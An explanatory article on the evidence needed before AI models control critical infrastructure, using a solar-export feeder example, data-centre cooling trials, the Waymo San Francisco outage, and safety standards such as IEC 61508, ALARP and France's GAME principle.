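# What evidence should be required before AI models act on critical infrastructure

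## How infrastructure is controlled, and where an AI model can act on it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks as underpinning safety, health and economic stability. Conventional computer programs have controlled much of this infrastructure for decades, and AI models are now joining them. Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, an AI research programme, and POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* identifies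 several that directly target grid operations.

A model can do well in trials of such work and still be unsafe in a live system, so engineers and regulators have to decide what evidence to require before it runs in one. That decision depends largely on where the model sits in the system and what it is allowed to do there without a person's approval.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *operational technology* for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. They monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves, circuit breakers and railway signals, and NIST finds them in all critical infrastructures.

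### From sensor to control room

An electricity substation shows how infrastructure is usually controlled. A sensor measures the voltage on the outgoing line. A local controller compares the reading with a target and, if the gap persists, moves the transformer's tap changer, a switch that raises or lowers the voltage by a small step. A supervisory system, commonly of a type called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many substations every few seconds and carries commands back to them. In the control room, operators see the whole network on their screens, change targets, switch lines in and out, and phone power stations. Each higher level covers more equipment and reacts more slowly, with the local controller responding in seconds and people in minutes.

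The Purdue Model, which began in factory automation, sorts the same equipment into numbered levels. The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies.

| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move equipment | Supply data for training models or spotting deviations |
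| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Plant-wide management systems, archives of past readings | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
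| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of operational data for threats and anomalies |

Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models, which generate text from a written prompt, mostly work at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the control network. Only the level 1 uses in the table could move equipment with no person in between.

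The levels describe where a program runs, so they can mislead about what it affects. A forecast computed on the business network becomes part of the control system when another program turns it into a command.

### Protection devices and the N-1 rule

Protection devices are separate from this chain. A protective relay measures current and voltage at one place. When the readings match the pattern of a short circuit or another fault, it opens a breaker. On a transmission line this takes roughly a tenth of a second, far too fast for anyone in the control room to take part. A household fuse is a cruder protection device, as is the railway equipment that brakes a train after it passes a red signal.

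Relays open breakers to contain faults. If a relay opens the wrong breaker, the power that was flowing through a healthy line shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, that wrong AI decisions in relaying or fault isolation could cause such cascading outages. Engineers still have a reason to try AI here, because a live wire lying on dry ground may draw so little current that an ordinary relay misses it. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report from IEEE PES PSRC, an engineering society's committee on relays, lists neural networks for finding such faults among its emerging applications.

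Grid operators also prepare for the loss of equipment. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components in service must be able to lose any one of them (a line, a transformer, a generator) without overloads, unacceptable voltages or further outages. Two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts are allowed to carry only 100 megawatts in total, because either one must be able to take over the whole flow if the other is lost.

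Checking the rule takes a lot of computing. A grid of 10,000 components has 10,000 single losses to examine and about 50 million pairs, and the answers change with the weather and demand. ERCOT, which manages 90% of Texas's electric load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that calculating the best dispatch under such security constraints is slow enough to restrict what staff can study in real time, and suggests using machine learning to speed it up. According to POWER, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Genesis Mission summit that there can be billions of plausible grid scenarios, while operators evaluate only a handful.

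The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component at a time. It does not cover an AI controller installed on a thousand lines that stays switched on and sends bad commands to all of them in the same minute. Checking only what happens when the controller goes silent would miss this failure. Software can also disrupt a grid through its effect on the people who run it. RAND describes thousands of simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators had AI, because those without it struggled to understand the unexpected moves of those who had it.

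### The running example: solar exports on one feeder

A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation or local transformer to the customers of a district or street. A learned controller could decide, every five minutes, how much solar power the homes on one feeder may export. It would make 105,120 decisions a year. The voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value everywhere on the feeder, or between 218.5 and 241.5 volts on a 230-volt supply. Within that band, more export is better because households earn from it and less solar power is wasted.

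The example is invented, but it has a close counterpart in Australia. Distribution companies there traditionally gave every solar home a fixed export limit, in some areas as low as 1.5 kilowatts according to CSIRO, the national science agency. Kuiper (2024), in *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar*, attributes this caution to the companies' limited view of flows in their own networks. In 2017 SA Power Networks, the distributor for South Australia, began developing software that forecasts a day ahead, in five-minute steps, how much export the local wires can take within their voltage and thermal limits. The earlier limit was 5 kilowatts per phase, regardless of where a home was on the network, according to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024). A field trial ran from September 2021 to June 2023. One manufacturer,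 Fronius, joined it through a cloud service with no extra hardware at the house, a route that doesn't fit well into the levels of the Purdue model.

The physics is simple enough to do by hand. Power flowing back along a feeder raises the voltage at the far end by a fraction of roughly

ΔV/V ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V²

where R is the resistance of the line, P the exported power, X the line's reactance and Q the reactive power (the part of the flow that oscillates back and forth and delivers no net energy). Take twenty homes at the end of a 400-volt three-phase feeder with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, and ignore Q. If each home exports 4 kilowatts, P is 80 kilowatts and the rise is 0.1 × 80,000 / 160,000, or 0.05. With the near end exactly at nominal, the far end sits at 1.05, the edge of the band. At 5 kilowatts each it reaches 1.0625. But if the near end starts at 0.98, the same homes can export 5.6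 kilowatts each before they hit the limit. A fixed rule has to assume the worst case all year, and a good controller can use the room when there is some.

In this example, an unsafe action is usually setting the export limit too high. Voltage then rises above the band, and SolarQuotes' *Dynamic solar connections explained* notes that high voltage may curtail or trip solar systems. If many inverters (the boxes that connect solar panels to the grid) trip together, their power is lost within seconds and the voltage drops. After a delay, they may reconnect and repeat the cycle. Too much export can also overheat the local transformer. Cutting exports suddenly can do harm too. If the utility has set the transformer's output voltage low to make room for solar, voltage at the far end of the line may fall below 0.95 once exports stop.

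A limit that is too low on one feeder mostly costs households money. But cutting 80 kilowatts on each of a thousand such feeders at once takes 80 megawatts away from the wider grid. Even on one street, a controller that sets an unsafe limit once in 10,000 decisions will do so about ten times a year.

### Fixed algorithms, learned models and language-model agents

A fixed algorithm follows rules that an engineer wrote. For example, the tap changer's controller steps the voltage down if it has stayed above target by a set margin for a set time. Anyone who has the code can trace why the tap changer moved.

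Engineers choose a learned model's general form, but its rule comes from data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past records or, in reinforcement learning, until trial and error produces actions that score well. Engineers can seldom tell from these numbers what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. ERCOT uses learned models to forecast the charge in the system's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. The shortest-range forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. The forecasting tool averages seven kinds of model and adds another neural network for some extreme weather.

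A language-model agent is a large language model that can use other programs as tools. Given a request or an alarm in ordinary language, it chooses a series of steps and calls those programs to carry them out. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent can also take a far wider range of actions than the feeder controller, which outputs only one number every five minutes.

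In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Priya Donti, who works on machine learning for power grids at MIT, gave a reason not to treat errors in grid software like errors in a language model. People can usually correct a slightly wrong answer from a language model in their heads, but an equally small error in a program that optimises a power grid can cause a large blackout.

### Five degrees of authority

How much a program may do does not depend on what sort of program it is. A relay with a few fixed rules can black out a district without anyone's approval, while Stewart and colleagues describe an AI assistant that California's grid operator is piloting to help staff work through outage reports. *Authority* here means what a model can bring about without a new human decision, and it has five degrees.

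| Degree of authority | What the model does | On the solar feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Predicts a quantity that people or other programs then use | Predicts how much export the feeder can take |
| Recommends | Proposes an action that a person may carry out | Suggests a limit, which an operator enters or ignores |
| Acts after approval | Prepares a command and sends it once a person agrees | Holds the new limit until an operator confirms it |
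| Acts alone within fixed limits | Sends commands unasked, inside bounds it cannot change | Sends any limit between 1.5 and 10 kilowatts per home |
| Acts without such limits | Sends any command the equipment will accept | Sends any limit at all |

Scales like this go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their descendants through to the levels used for self-driving cars. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, ranks each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, and the scale here follows that test. By that test, a program that investigates an entire network but can only read data has less authority than a simple controller allowed to carry out one recovery action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous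 Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same divisions: recommending, acting after approval, and acting alone within set limits. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the highest level leaves the user with activity logs and an emergency off switch. An off switch ends a run of bad commands only after somebody has noticed it, so a model with no other restraint still counts as acting without limits.

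Most real systems are near the top of the table. ERCOT's battery tool makes forecasts. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission operator's control room, recommends several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, with the evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it shown to be reliable, robust and explainable in that role before anyone explores a more advanced one. Entergy Louisiana's system goes further. According to Stewart and colleagues, it uses smart-meter data to reroute power around problems automatically, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

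A model with little authority can still cause harm, since operators who trust a bad load forecast can end up short of reserve generation. How much authority a model should have also depends on the task and how often it requires a decision. Stewart and colleagues would let an AI model send customers outage texts without supervision, but would have a person supervise one that controls a transmission breaker. Approving every decision on the solar feeder would mean 288 confirmations a day for a single line, so a utility with thousands of feeders would soon want the controller to act alone within fixed limits. Those limits apply to the command, in kilowatts, while the voltage band is the result the command has to achieve. A ceiling of 10 kilowatts per home would not by itself keep the example feeder within that band.

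### Safety and security, verification and validation

Safety, as CISA uses the word, concerns equipment that can physically harm people or property. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Suppose the feeder controller causes an overvoltage by allowing too much export on a mild public holiday, when demand is low and its training data included few similar days. That is a safety failure without an attacker. If an intruder causes the same overvoltage by falsifying the voltage readings, a security failure has led to a safety failure. A utility that tests only its defences against intruders learns little about how the controller will behave on unusual days.

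Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system, or a model of it, is adequate for its real use. CISA tells operators to do both continuously, and success at one can hide failure at the other. For example, an engineer might verify that, in a computer model of the feeder, no limit the controller can issue lifts the voltage above 1.05. But the utility's records might give the wrong cable. If the true resistance is 0.14 ohms instead of the recorded 0.1, the 80 kilowatts that should bring the far end to 1.05 would bring it to 1.07, even if the verification was flawless. Nobody would find out without measuring the voltage on the street.

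## What a proof of concept shows and what it leaves open

Companies usually move a model onto real equipment in stages. A *proof of concept* shows that the model can do a task usefully under chosen conditions. A *pilot* is a time-limited trial in or beside a real system, usually under extra supervision. *Deployment* is routine operation in a live system. For the solar feeder, a proof of concept might run the controller on a computer against last summer's voltage readings. In a pilot, the controller would set real export limits on one street for three months while an engineer watched. In deployment, it might run a thousand streets with no one assigned to watch them.

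Industry uses the term "proof of concept" more loosely. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a "joint proof of concept" for a system that controls cooling equipment. The work is due to start in July 2026 and is meant to lead to a commercial product. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI tools remain at the pilot stage on US electricity grids. It cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators preferred software that advises them.

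### Value claims and safety claims

Most pilots test a *value claim*, for example that the model saves energy, money or labour. Testing a *safety claim*, that the model rarely causes serious harm, requires different data.

Suppose a 90-day trial alternates daily between the feeder controller and the old fixed limit. The controller lets each home export an average of 6 kilowatt-hours more per day, while the weather changes the daily figure by about 8 kilowatt-hours either way. With 45 days of each, the uncertainty in the average gain is about 8 × √(2/45), or 1.7 kilowatt-hours. The gain is more than three times that, so the trial is long enough to establish the value claim. But a controller that causes one serious overvoltage a year would probably cause none during the trial. Even if one occurred and cut exports to zero for five minutes, average exports over the trial would fall by well under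 0.1 per cent.

To support the safety claim, the utility would need to know how often the voltage came close to the limit, which difficult days the trial included, and what happened each time the fallback took over. It could not learn any of this from a good average score. Machine learning picks up the predominant patterns in data, as Donti told Latitude Media, and on a grid averages often aren't enough.

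Utilities mostly publish results about the value of their software. Utility Dive collected several from US demonstrations around 2025. Avista, a north-western utility, cut service calls about high bills by 27% within a year of installing software that works out which appliance caused the increase. In Missouri, similar software analysed electric-car charging by 10,000 Ameren customers and identified 73 for whom better-managed charging could save the utility from expensive upgrades. Neither figure is a failure rate, but that hardly matters here because a wrong guess about a bill doesn't move any equipment. Failure rates matter more for Utilidata, whose software runs inside smart meters and reads electrical data 32,000 times a second. A demonstration with the University of Michigan showed that utilities could use it to steady the voltage swings that car charging causes. Utility Dive doesn't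 report how often the software responded wrongly.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Cooling plants have the longest public record of learned control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a model that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems, the figure DeepMind had announced. Researchers later criticised the claim as hard to reproduce, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

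The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve the savings on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints, and a local control system checks that choice against its own constraints. In the terms used for the solar feeder, the model had gone from recommending to acting alone within fixed limits.

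The local check was one of eight safety mechanisms. Others discarded actions in which the AI had low confidence and returned control smoothly to conventional rules if the AI broke a constraint or an operator wanted it off. Google also limited the model to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao publish the efficiency curve but don't report how often an operator or an automatic mechanism took control away from the model. Their evidence therefore supports the value claim much better than the safety claim.

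### The trials at two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of two later trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. The sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, from up to 100,000 combinations.

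Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days, so that the weather and weekly pattern of demand were similar for both. The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings compared with an ordinary plant would probably be larger.

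The learned controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It could guarantee the command constraints by checking each command before sending it. For the sensor constraints, it relied on predictions and met them most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and the AI took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the AI off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. Luo and colleagues describe these handovers but do not say how often they happened.

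*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Others have since gone further. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues gave a model direct control of cooling units in a large commercial data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments (about 83 days), the model saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy without violating any safety constraint.

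In March 2026 the cooling-software company Phaidra (2026) reported that its agents cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% in live tests when computing load jumped. The cloud company CoreWeave is now extending the agents across its liquid-cooled data centres. Still, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

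### Five premises between a pilot and deployment

An operator who has seen three good months may want to run the controller permanently. The argument is that the model caused no serious harm in the pilot and so will cause little or none in deployment. That follows only if:

- deployment brings the same conditions as the pilot;
- people supervise the model as closely as before;
- the software stays the same;
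- the model runs on the same scale;
- the pilot lasted long enough to meet the rare events that matter.

Luo and colleagues ran their cooling trials in months when the weather was changing between cool and warm, to expose the controller to a variety of conditions. It saved the most energy when the weather was cool and demand was low. In hot weather with high demand, the equipment ran close to full capacity, which left the controller less room to improve efficiency. A plant running at full capacity also has little to spare if the controller makes a mistake, so the conditions that add least to the savings may be the most important for safety.

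Even if the weather repeats exactly, the controller causes *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. The controller applies settings that its predecessor never used, and the plant responds in ways that the old records don't contain. A forecasting model doesn't change the plant if nobody acts on its forecasts.

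Early on, Luo and colleagues trained a model on historical data in which Trane's rule-based controller had kept many settings the same. The model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the state of the plant, and ignored the settings. Its predictions were accurate while the old controller ran the plant, but useless for choosing settings. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and checking whether its prediction changed as an engineer would expect. For some relationships, they had to discard the old data and train only on data the AI had produced while running the plant, though there was only about a tenth as much.

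A feeder controller would have the same problem. Records from years with a fixed limit of 5 kilowatts cannot show what happens to the voltage at 8 kilowatts. Once the controller allows 8, households may buy larger solar systems, so within a few years the street could have more solar capacity than it did when the records were made.

A controller can also come to depend on a fault. At one plant, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learned controller compensated by setting the chillers to 47°F, which kept the pipe at 45°F. This was sensible, but if a technician then corrected the chiller sensors, the same setting would put the water 2°F over the limit until the model adapted. Luo and colleagues saw such a jump in the readings after a recalibration.

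The supervision was also unusual. Engineers regularly compared the AI's choices with those of the old controller, repaired bad sensor data, and loosened constraints that conflicted with one another. A hand-written rule replaced the model for choosing how many chillers to run, because the effects of that choice lasted too long for the model to predict well. The good record is therefore due to both the model and its engineers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale use would have to work with less engineering at each building. The evidence from Google's advisory phase is similarly limited, because managers could reject bad recommendations. The savings from that phase do not show what would have happened if the plant had carried out every recommendation.

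The software also changed during the trial, as the researchers retrained the model daily and fixed bugs. Because the AI ran the plant on alternate days, the three-month result is an average over a few dozen versions, each of which controlled the plant for about a day. The final version, which a customer would receive, had hardly any operating record of its own.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

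Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver, far more experience than any cooling trial had provided, before a large, rare event occurred. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check out of caution early in its deployment, and the check worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

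Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in response to questions from California's utilities commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

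City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists 63 cars that people had to retrieve and an ambulance that was delayed 40 minutes. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

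Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". If he is right, testing the cars one at a time would not have found the problem, because each car did what its designers intended and there were too few people to answer.

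Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the city. That is good evidence of safety in ordinary driving, but we can infer little from it about whether the fleet will block an ambulance in an emergency.

The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. Other unusual events have still stranded several cars at once. In July 2026, holiday gridlock drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused service again when a storm flooded streets that its cars could not navigate (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

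### Why many copies fail together

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote staff. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About eight cars will need help at any moment, and almost never more than 20, so 70 assistants seem like enough. But a power cut can make many cars need help at once. If one in ten does, there are 83 cars for 70 assistants, and the stalled cars make conditions worse for the rest. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and warns against treating each vehicle as independent when it is part of a larger system.

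Copies of a learned controller have even more in common, since they share the same parameters and the same gaps in training data. On neighbouring feeders they also meet the same weather. Suppose a controller that sets a limit every five minutes is installed on 1,000 feeders, and one in 10,000 of its limits is unsafe. If the errors are independent, one feeder gets an unsafe limit about every 50 minutes, with little effect on the wider grid. If every copy errs on the same occasions, all 1,000 feeders get unsafe limits in the same five minutes, about ten times a year. Each feeder has the same failure rate in both cases, so a pilot on one feeder would produce the same data, however long it ran.

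### What only a live trial can teach

There is still a good argument for live trials. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, and the historical data could not show the effect of settings that nobody had tried. Feeding live data to a model without carrying out its decisions (*shadow running*) would not have shown this either, because the plant would not have run at the new settings.

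The trials also revealed requirements that people had not managed to write down in advance. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every constraint in mathematical form. Some conflicts between constraints appeared only when the program found no permitted action. Other constraints proved too strict when the old controller did things that the AI was forbidden to do. CSIS wants the US government to support more demonstrations on the grid, in part because slow adoption delays improvements in reliability and cost.

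A live trial exposes other people to risk. Meta (2022) built its cooling simulator because a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a separate test bed with 22 servers because safety violations are unacceptable in a commercial data centre. Stewart and colleagues warn that early adopters suffer the consequences of poor implementations, which on a grid could include damage to safety or reliability.

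Live trials are therefore easiest to justify where a mistake would do little harm before a tested fallback takes over, such as a cooling plant's previous control rules. Such a trial could also provide better safety evidence than most have so far if its operators published every exit from AI control, override and near miss along with the savings.

Some events are too destructive or too rare to wait for in a pilot. After the power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some sort of proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. A Waymo pilot could provide that proof only if an earthquake struck during it.

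## Who carries the burden of proof, and how strict it should be

Koopman wants robotaxi companies to prove that their cars would cope with an earthquake. The alternative would be to make the city prove that they wouldn't. The *burden of proof* determines who must supply the evidence and what happens if nobody does. The *standard of proof* is how strong that evidence must be. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must make the jury sure of guilt. Someone who sues over a broken contract also carries the burden, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

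A utility could be allowed to run an AI model until somebody shows that it is dangerous, or barred from running it until somebody shows that it is safe. The choice between these permissive and restrictive defaults matters most when evidence is thin, as it is after a typical pilot. Suppose the feeder controller has run for 90 days without an overvoltage, which is too short a time to tell whether it would cause one a year. Under the permissive default, it stays on and the neighbours discover any fault. Under the restrictive default, the utility must turn it off and either gather more data or give up the extra exports.

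British safety law puts the burden of proof on the operator. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a company accused of not doing everything "reasonably practicable" for safety has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 1975 a member of parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the minister refused because the law already obliges such defendants to consider which precautions are practicable. There is a similar reason to put the burden on operators of AI, since the utility and its supplier hold the logs, the training data and the record of overrides, while a householder whose appliances are damaged has none of them. But section 40 applies only once there is a prosecution, so it doesn't stop a company from switching on an AI controller.

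### Failure rates under IEC 61508

Safety engineers often express the requirement as a maximum failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, decide what frequency is tolerable, and require a safety function reliable enough to bring the frequency down to that level. In an example from IEC (2022), an unprotected system would have an accident that kills one person about every 10 years. A safety function that makes the accident 80 times rarer, or about once in 800 years, falls within SIL 1.

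The standard rates a function by how often it fails when needed if the plant needs it no more than about once a year, and by dangerous failures per hour if it is in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Failures when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 114 years |
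| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The feeder controller makes 12 decisions an hour. To meet even the loosest limit for SIL 1, it could make at most one dangerous decision in 1.2 million. A controller that sets an unsafe limit once in 10,000 decisions exceeds that rate by a factor of 120.

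*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for railways. Accuracy targets for AI models are typically 80 to 99%, far short of what the SIL rates require, and railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. Accuracy does not measure how often a system fails dangerously, since many errors are harmless and another device may catch the rest. But a feeder controller that was right 99% of the time would reach SIL 1 only if fewer than one in 12,000 of its errors were dangerous.

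It is also hard to show that a learned model has reached any of these levels. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails because it wears out at random, but software fails systematically, from mistakes that are in the specification or code from the start. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, 44% of which were caused primarily by the specification. The usual practice for software is therefore to require rigorous development methods instead of a measured failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this is not enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A developer could therefore follow every recommended step and still not know how often the controller will be wrong.

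Other industries set stricter limits where a failure would do more harm. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists several of these limits, including at most 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and, in Britain, a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year for a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people. The reactor limit is almost 900 times stricter per hour.

### Reasonable precautions and equivalent safety

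*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, this means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed failure rate. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

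HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start by expecting operators to take a safety measure even if it costs up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. For example, a voltage sensor at the end of the feeder might cost £3,000 a year and remove a fire risk that the utility values at £2,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensor, but the utility would have to install it under a factor of two.

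When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects operators to follow existing practice as far as it applies, and presumes they will add any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. This approach suits learned controllers, because a regulator can require a sensor or a fallback without knowing the model's exact failure rate. But a close decision still needs an estimate of the risk, and for rare failures of a learned model, that estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

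French law requires a new rail, metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as an existing one, a principle known by its French initials as GAME. Under *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for such transport, a developer may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with fewer individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. The developer also may not count the benefit of drawing people out of cars, because counting this benefit would lower the safety of future systems. The comparison takes account of advances in good practice, so the required level of safety rises over time.

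If an innovation has no comparable predecessor, its developer must carry out an explicit risk analysis. Where a project needs authorisation, the state must also approve its safety files. STRMTG now applies the same principle to automated road transport in a guide it updated in November 2025.

The obvious comparison for the feeder controller is the old fixed limit of 5 kilowatts per home. The controller might cause fewer everyday overvoltages than the fixed limit and still fail the French test because, unlike the limit, it could cut exports on thousands of feeders at once.

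### The argument for a strict burden

The case for barring AI control until somebody has shown it to be safe rests on four premises.

A faulty AI system in critical infrastructure can do a lot of harm. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a bank, where a faulty AI model might send a customer a false fraud warning, with a utility, where a faulty AI controller could cut off electricity or water.

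Much of the harm falls on residents, who did not choose the feeder controller or consent to its risks. The supplier earns money from the software, the utility may put off buying a thicker cable, and homes with solar panels earn more from exports. A neighbour without panels may gain little but is exposed to the same overvoltage, which is worst at the far end of the line, whoever owns the panels. Companies that can pass damage on to others tend to accept more risk than residents would. HSE traces its work on tolerable risk to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

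The harm also spreads from line to line and across copies of the same controller. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

A system's average performance is weak evidence of how it will perform in extreme conditions. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rare conditions in which many things go wrong together can account for most of the cost to society. Suppose a controller saves $10 million a year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $20 billion. On average it loses $10 million a year, but there is a 99% chance that its first ten years will show only savings.

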